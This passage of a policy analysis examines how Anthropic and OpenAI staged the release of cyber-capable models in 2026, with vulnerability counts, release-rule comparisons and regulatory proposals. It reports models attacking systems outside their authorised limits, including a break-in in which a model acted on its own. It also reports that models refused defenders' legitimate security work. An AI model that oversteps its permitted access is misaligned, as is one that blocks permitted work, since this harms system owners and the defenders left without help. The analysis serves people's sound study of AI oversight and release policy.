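On that day the company also concluded that Astra was Critical, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a test that used attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answered about one in twelve of these requests. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in with the most difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests,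 and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both sets of tests itself.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the first testers of Astra's advanced functions included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), would not say when the general release would come. The release began two days later, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The launch came 27 days after the first public warning.

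### An older model for more people

On 5 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, NDTV reported. The older model had been out for 87 days. This lets a small group look for problems with the strongest model while a larger group gets one whose problems are better known. The larger group also loses less by waiting for the new model.

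But GPT-5.6-Cyber, the older and weaker model to which OpenAI widened access, was not safer in every respect. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of whether a model attacks services outside the limits its user has set. Without the additional instructions that OpenAI gives it in real use, GPT-6 Cyber went outside the limits in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

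That choice makes sense if the main danger is a malicious customer, who could do more with GPT-6 Cyber, but less sense if it is a model acting on its own, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Vetting customers does nothing to prevent that, so OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and on customers to keep the model in isolated systems.

### What the restricted periods produced

Nearly all the figures for flaws found during the restricted stages come from the two companies. The next table lists these figures alongside the outside evidence for each group of findings.

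| Models and time | What the company claims | Evidence from maintainers and others |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April to early June | Partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws | The partners maintain much of the software, but the total is Anthropic's |
| OpenAI's models, to June | Five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, more than ten in Safari's browser engine, and a 23-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD | Mozilla patched a flaw in Firefox, and contestants then withdrew their Firefox entries |
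| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Two linked flaws in Chrome's engine, and over 400 in an operating system kernel | Google fixed one Chrome flaw and gave it a public reference number |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | 81 unknown Firefox flaws, and working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws | Mozilla rated the 81 as high severity and began fixing them, according to OpenAI |

The most interesting outside evidence concerns the June findings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks on popular software, Mozilla patched a flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams entered to attack Firefox then withdrew. They may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that several of them had been relying on the same flaw. If so, other skilled people already knew about the flaw and were keeping it to themselves, and the patch removed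 a real danger.

OpenAI's coding tool also flagged patterns that matched four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, before those flaws received public reference numbers and fixes. This is a useful check because it includes the flaws the tool missed. The Hacker News (2026) lists 24 further exploits that OpenAI's models had written for the Linux kernel by June, each of which would give an ordinary user more control of a computer than they should have.

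GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown and 360 had already been reported. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits with the same testing system.

Reports conflict on whether all the flaws were patched, and they probably were not. The Vanguard USA cites a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched every flaw, but it also cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had prepared patches for the 948, which does not mean the patches had been applied. OpenAI itself claimed less, according to ETV Bharat and NDTV. It said it had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes, and that Mozilla had begun to include repairs in Firefox.

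TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each working exploit. At that price, a large company can find flaws much faster than volunteers can deal with the reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this burden by having security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. The security company Trail of Bits assigned its whole research organisation to the effort, which had covered 19 projects by June.

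### How many flaws were fixed in time

The best measure of what a delay achieved is the number of flaws that maintainers repaired before access widened. Anthropic's June announcement gives the number found but not the number fixed. Many repairs were unfinished in November, when OpenAI published its results and began giving customers GPT-6 Cyber. Many were also unfinished in August, when it released GPT-5.6-Cyber while still disclosing the 400 kernel flaws. A few repairs clearly came before wider access, such as Google's fix to Chrome before the August release.

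For Glasswing, the more important deadline was around 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 and anyone could download a model with strong hacking abilities. That was 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The dates when Anthropic admitted more partners are the wrong deadline, because the new partners were defenders and the public got a model with its hacking abilities blocked.

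A rough calculation shows how many flaws might still have been open then. Suppose that partners found 10,000 flaws at a steady rate over the *T* = 56 days to 2 June, and that each flaw takes *m* days on average to fix, with the same chance of a fix every day. The share still open after a further *t* days is

(*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)) × e^(−*t*/*m*)

If vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws, as they did for Project Zero's reports in 2021, 61% would still have been open on 2 June. By 28 August, 87 days later, 11% would have been open, or about 1,150 flaws. If repairs took twice as long, about 3,350 would have been open on that date.

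The true number was probably higher. Project Zero sends well-documented reports to vendors that are used to receiving them, whereas Glasswing's partners had to verify a large number of findings before anyone could start on a fix. Partners also kept finding flaws after 2 June, and the calculation leaves out the time users take to install patches. Even so, it suggests that a delay of this length can help a great deal if patching proceeds at a normal speed. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many of the 10,000 flaws had patches when GLM-5.3's weights were released.

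### Defenders outside the programmes

Some security researchers complain that the restrictions leave them worse equipped than criminals. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, they say Daybreak Blue still limits them, while attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading companies' models had often refused requests from many defenders.

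OpenAI's own test supports part of the complaint. It measured how often models completed requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue customers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Daybreak Red customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says it could not verify these figures. In a later, similar test, Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue access, and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

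These tests contain the most sensitive requests, so they do not show how Blue performs at reviewing code or investigating a break-in, the work OpenAI recommends it for. Refusals can obstruct that work too. According to Forlini, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to respond to the July break-in only because Anthropic's models had refused to help. This happened before Daybreak Blue existed, so it is evidence that filters can block defenders in an emergency, but not that the new tier does the same.

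Many people are left out, by the developers' own estimates. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then included about 200 organisations, or at most one in a thousand of those. OpenAI says Daybreak has since grown to thousands of security professionals.

OpenAI acknowledged before Astra's launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and said it would adjust them. It argues that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from their own behaviour, so it checks identity, monitors use and asks customers to declare that their work is authorised. Teams that need more than Blue allows can apply for Red. Anthropic responds that it needed a wide safety margin to release the rest of Fable 5 to the public.

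OpenAI also says it uses a significant amount of its computing power to repair open-source software for free, and it has announced a $1 billion initiative for professionals who protect critical infrastructure. The free repairs help everyone who uses the software, including people who could never pass the vetting, but they do not help a company check its own private code or respond to an attack in progress.

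The complaint is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well. A filter that blocks those tasks hardly hinders an attacker, who can download another model, but it hinders a defender whose employer forbids unapproved software. For tasks that open-weight models can't yet do, the filter still withholds help from attackers. A developer that wants to reduce the harm to defenders could therefore relax its filters for each type of task once open-weight models can do it well. None of the stages in either table worked that way.

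### Misuse and unauthorised access

The most serious known incident during these months, the Hugging Face break-in, involved no customer. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not learn of it for a week. One of the models involved was unreleased and has since been shut down. A schedule that only controls outsiders' access would not have prevented the break-in, because the danger arose before any outsider had the model.

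Neither Anthropic's June announcements nor OpenAI's announcements of August and early September report an attack by a vetted customer or a theft of a restricted model. This is weak evidence of safety, because the companies would have reasons not to publicise such an incident. Even if none of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations had misused the model, the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate among similar organisations would be about 1.5% by the rule of three, or 3,000 out of 200,000 organisations.

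Access also extends beyond the approved customers. TechRadar reports that OpenAI lets approved security companies build its models into products and services for their own clients, whom OpenAI may know much less well. OpenAI announced that individual Daybreak users would need a physical security key from 1 September, to make shared or stolen logins less useful. In November it reported more attempts to misuse AI, by criminals and by groups trying to use its models' answers to copy them. This does not show whether any of the attempts came from vetted customers.

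Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default on its Mythos models so that it can investigate misuse, and it introduced the same rule for Fable 5 despite customers' objections. This kind of monitoring helps only if the developer notices a problem in time, which can take a while even on the developer's own systems. In July, OpenAI was unaware of a problem on its systems for a week.

### How much was planned

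Anthropic said from the beginning that trusted organisations would get access before the public, but it did not announce the timing of the stages in advance. It named a readiness condition for general release, but the condition had no measurable threshold, so nobody outside the company could have known on 2 June that Anthropic would consider it met on 9 June.

The US government decided three of the eight moves in Anthropic's table. Two others carried out intentions that Anthropic had already stated. These were the release of Fable 5 and the expansion of the verification programme, which came four months after the company said it was planning one. Anthropic chose the timing of the other three, which were the June expansion of Glasswing and the new versions in September and November. This can fairly be called a staged release with a general direction, but the moves were mostly separate decisions.

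OpenAI came closer to following a rule written beforehand. Its framework had tied stronger safeguards to the Critical level years before Astra existed, and the company slowed its work when it could not rule that level out. This is some evidence that a readiness condition can delay a valuable product, although OpenAI judged both when the condition applied and when it was met. The framework did not determine how long the delay would last or who would get access next. OpenAI described the stages of Astra's release only two days before they began, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results that no one could have built into a timetable.

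A hospital that wanted to prepare would have learned little from either company. In April it could have guessed that a public version of Mythos was some way off, but not that one would arrive in 63 days, become unavailable after three days and return 19 days later. In August it could have known that Astra was coming and that safeguards would come first. The clearest notice from either company came in November, when OpenAI said that all approved Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber within weeks. If OpenAI made it a rule to open each security model to all Red customers when it releases the next one, those customers could plan ahead.

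## Choosing a schedule and keeping to it under competition

Anthropic and OpenAI changed course too often in 2026 for their records to show which release rule works best. A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare, because the events can stay the same while the rule changes.

### One case under three rules

At month 0, a company has a model that writes working exploits. Only vetted security firms can use it, but the company wants to publish the weights eventually. Under a timed release, it publishes them at month 6. Under periodic reassessment, it reviews the decision every two months and publishes once enough people have installed defences against the attacks the model makes possible. Under event-triggered release, it publishes as soon as another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

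The defences are ready at either month 3 or month 8, and the other developer publishes at either month 5 or month 11. For now, we assume the reviewers make no mistakes. The table shows when the company publishes and how far that is from when the defences are ready.

| Defences ready | Replication | Fixed date | Review every two months | Release on replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 6 (3 months after) | Month 4 (1 month after) | Month 5 (2 months after) |
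| Month 3 | Month 11 | Month 6 (3 months after) | Month 4 (1 month after) | Month 11 (8 months after) |
| Month 8 | Month 5 | Month 6 (2 months before) | Month 8 (same month) | Month 5 (3 months before) |
| Month 8 | Month 11 | Month 6 (2 months before) | Month 8 (same month) | Month 11 (3 months after) |

The reviews do best, as expected when the reviewers always know whether the defences are ready. The fixed date can fall before or after the defences are ready. The replication trigger does worst when the defences are ready at month 3 and nobody else builds the model until month 11, because the company then withholds a useful tool for eight months after it has become safe to release.

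If another developer replicates the model at month 5 and the defences are not ready until month 8, attackers have that developer's version for three months before people can defend themselves, whichever rule the company follows. Waiting until month 8 to publish, instead of publishing at month 5 or 6, would prevent only the extra harm that the company's own version makes possible. The company could protect people better by using the first five months to help finish the defences sooner.

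### When the reviewers make mistakes

If the defences are ready at month 8, the company holds three reviews before then, at months 2, 4 and 6. Suppose that at each of these the reviewers have a 20% chance of wrongly passing the model, independently of the other reviews. The chance that the company publishes too soon is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

The mistake could come as early as month 2, six months before the defences are ready. If replication comes at month 11, the public is exposed without defences for an average of

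6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.128 ≈ 2.1 months

The fixed date exposes the public for exactly two months, which is slightly less than the average exposure under reviews this unreliable. If the reviewers wrongly passed the model only 5% of the time, the average would fall to about 0.6 months.

Mistakes matter less if the company opens hosted access instead of publishing weights, because it can close access at the next review. Each wrong pass then lasts two months, and the average exposure is 1.2 months (3 × 0.2 × 2).

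### Which rule fits which circumstances

Periodic reassessment suits a developer with reliable tests and enough lead time for several reviews. The tests need to be most reliable when the next stage is publishing the weights. Weaker tests can be enough for hosted access if the developer keeps reviewing after opening access and is willing to withdraw it.

A fixed date is most useful when one identifiable party has to prepare, as with a reported software flaw. The date also has to fall within the developer's lead time. In the example, month 6 is too late to prevent exposure if the other developer publishes at month 5.

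A replication trigger makes more sense if the developer cannot measure the defences at all but independent testers can compare the two models. Even then, a long lead time leaves the capability unused, and a short one causes release before people are prepared. Replication, like a leak, is a better trigger for giving more vetted defenders access than for publishing the weights.

### A combined rule

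A developer can combine the useful parts of all three rules. For example, it could set a minimum wait of four months, then review the model at month 4 and every two months afterwards against a readiness condition it wrote at the start. If independent testers confirm that somebody else has published an equivalent, the developer holds the next review immediately, and later reviews keep their original dates. If a review is inconclusive, the capability stays withheld.

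The next table shows the results of applying this rule to the same four situations, assuming that testers confirm the replication immediately. In the last column, the assumed chance that reviewers pass an unready model is again 20%.

| Defences ready | Replication | Reviews held | Release if reviews are accurate | Chance of releasing too soon if reviewers err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 4 | Month 4 | 0% |
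| Month 3 | Month 11 | Month 4 | Month 4 | 0% |
| Month 8 | Month 5 | Months 4, 5 and 8 | Month 8 | 36% |
| Month 8 | Month 11 | Months 4, 6 and 8 | Month 8 | 36% |

With accurate reviewers, the release months are the same as under ordinary two-monthly reviews. The minimum wait helps when reviewers make mistakes, because it removes the review at month 2, which reduces the chance of a premature release from 49% to 36%. If the defences were ready at month 1, the wait would delay the benefits by two months. A 36% chance is still far too high for a dangerous model, so the company would also need better tests.

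Bringing a review forward does not change the release month in any of these four situations. If the defences were ready halfway through month 4, though, the company could publish at month 5 instead of month 6. If they are not ready, the reviewers can still use the month 5 meeting to admit more defenders. The readiness condition might also allow release at month 5, but only if the reviewers compare the two models and find that the company's own version would now add more benefit than harm.

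This provision also gives the company a planned response to a rival. Without one, managers who are losing customers will have to either ignore the rival or drop the schedule.

### Why a developer may abandon its schedule

Suppose two companies have each promised not to release until month 8. If both wait, each earns 10. If one releases at month 6 while the other waits, the early company earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both release early, each earns 8. Whatever the other company does, each earns 4 more by releasing early, so both have a reason to break the promise even though each would earn more if both kept it.

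A penalty of more than 4 would remove the incentive to release early. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be more than 8. A company's reputation and its own concern about harm can partly substitute for a penalty, but investors may push for early release. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its stock market debut in November that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

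Anthropic had already dropped its best-known promise of this kind, on 24 February 2026. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason much like the example above. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

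Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability levels meant to trigger new safeguards had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company also pointed to slow government action and to safeguards that no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

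Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a problem for any schedule with a readiness condition, but it is not reason enough alone to drop the condition. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It also says its old policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that the commitment affected its work.

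The argument about competitors is stronger, though Anthropic acknowledged that when it gave up the pledge, it had not yet faced the choice it feared between pausing and keeping up with a less careful rival. It replaced the pledge by separating what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such a conditional promise avoids the worst outcome in the example, in which one company waits and earns 4, but it works only if each company can check what the others are doing.

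People disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a company would delay a model if necessary, and thought it would be odd if that meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

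A developer could avoid that dispute by defining the conditions for abandoning a schedule as precisely as the conditions for release. For example, it could promise that before abandoning the schedule it will give 30 days' notice and publish its evidence that a rival has released an equivalent capability without comparable safeguards. The public would then at least know when the schedule no longer applied.

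OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". They give no figure, and they had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage because the post argues for shared standards. They also complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, the problem that conditional promises are supposed to solve.

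### Two proposals for shared rules

Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This resembles an industry-wide staged release with a readiness condition at each stage, but it would also govern what companies build. On the same day, Amodei proposed a law that would give a public authority the power to stop them.

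| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer has to show | Sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold, and at the first one that people can monitor the model | Safety and security standards that match the model's capability |
| Evidence | A measure called perplexity, with other evaluations | Risk assessments, with tests and audits by the government or licensed outsiders |
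| Who decides | Not stated | A public authority |
| What happens if the developer fails | Not stated | The authority can block release, training or internal use |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested common limits eight days earlier. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to commit to staying within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and these may come faster than improvements in monitoring.

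Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the *N* tokens that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score for developers' models.

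Pachocki acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. They predict the word equally well (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Developers could correct for this by measuring the score per character of the same text.

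Other weaknesses are harder to correct. InfoCom also reports that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. Because perplexity is averaged over all kinds of text, it is a poor guide to a particular danger. When Moonshot removed security data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell, but its perplexity on ordinary text probably changed little.

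Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Under such an agreement, both companies in the example would be supposed to wait until month 8, but either would still gain just as much by releasing at month 6.

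Amodei's proposal provides for enforcement. Mynavi News reports that it would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and before they release it generally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. The authority could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only under a clearly defined procedure. The law would also require evaluators with the same access as employees, and the 60-to-90-day wait.

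Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that breaks them can put the public at risk even if all the others keep them. The federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further. A company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. But he opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

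### Objections to common schedules

Some critics think shared rules would protect the companies that propose them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council. He calls Dario Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that established companies can influence common standards more easily than new competitors can.

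Limiting the rules to frontier companies answers much of this objection, because a company that adapts a small model for business customers would not have to comply. A new competitor would still face the costs as it approached the frontier. The exemption would also leave out smaller models that people can download and alter, which may be dangerous too. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by basing the duties on a model's tested ability to cause harm instead of its developer's size, and by paying for small developers' tests.

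Another objection is that blocking powers concentrate control in the government. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, makes this point in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure. A regulator could block a harmless model by mistake or to punish a company, or approve a dangerous one under political pressure. If Anthropic's account is right, the June order against its models mistakenly blocked harmless ones. A deadline for publishing reasons and a quick appeal would reduce that danger, and Amodei's clearly defined procedure could include both.

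Verification may be the most difficult problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports audits but doubts anyone has worked out how to make them effective, since a company could write a risk report that meets the requirements but reveals little. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised. Protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and inconvenient even for a well-meaning company.

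Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that better access would be enough. He criticises rules that require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to make ad hoc judgements under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies could go on taking risks with official approval. He also thinks that a rule that only blocks deployment acts too late, since thieves could steal a company's research methods even if it never deployed a dangerous model. Amodei's plan partly addresses this last concern by covering training and internal use, but its authority would still have to judge safety on the evidence that Westover considers inadequate.

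Critics of Amodei also question whether Anthropic would support his plan. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. By his account, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock says he agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay and would change his mind if Anthropic backed a strong bill. Amodei says he will make such legislation one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to the next serious bill will be better evidence of its position than either man's statement.

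### What regulators can already stop

The US government has already stopped the release of models like these, though it had no law designed for the purpose. *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (Mandiner, 2026) reports Representative Ted Lieu as saying that the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time. The law did not give the government a general power to delay a release until a model is safe. The order covered only foreign nationals, so a company able to check its users' nationality might have continued to serve Americans.

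The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power. The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that does not comply. This is most useful against hosted models, since nobody can recall published weights. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps. Three of them are the lack of a power to stop, the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release, and the lack of a legal power to get access to models for testing.

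The Frontier Act, introduced in the US Congress in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the case of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and, according to Common Dreams, to pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

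None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled, but its prospects could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Democrats may still face resistance from President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

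The wording of any new power for regulators will matter most for the release of weights. On the day a company publishes a dangerous model, an attack may still be months away, because criminals first have to learn how to use it. A regulator that could act only when catastrophe was imminent might have to wait until it could no longer recall the model.
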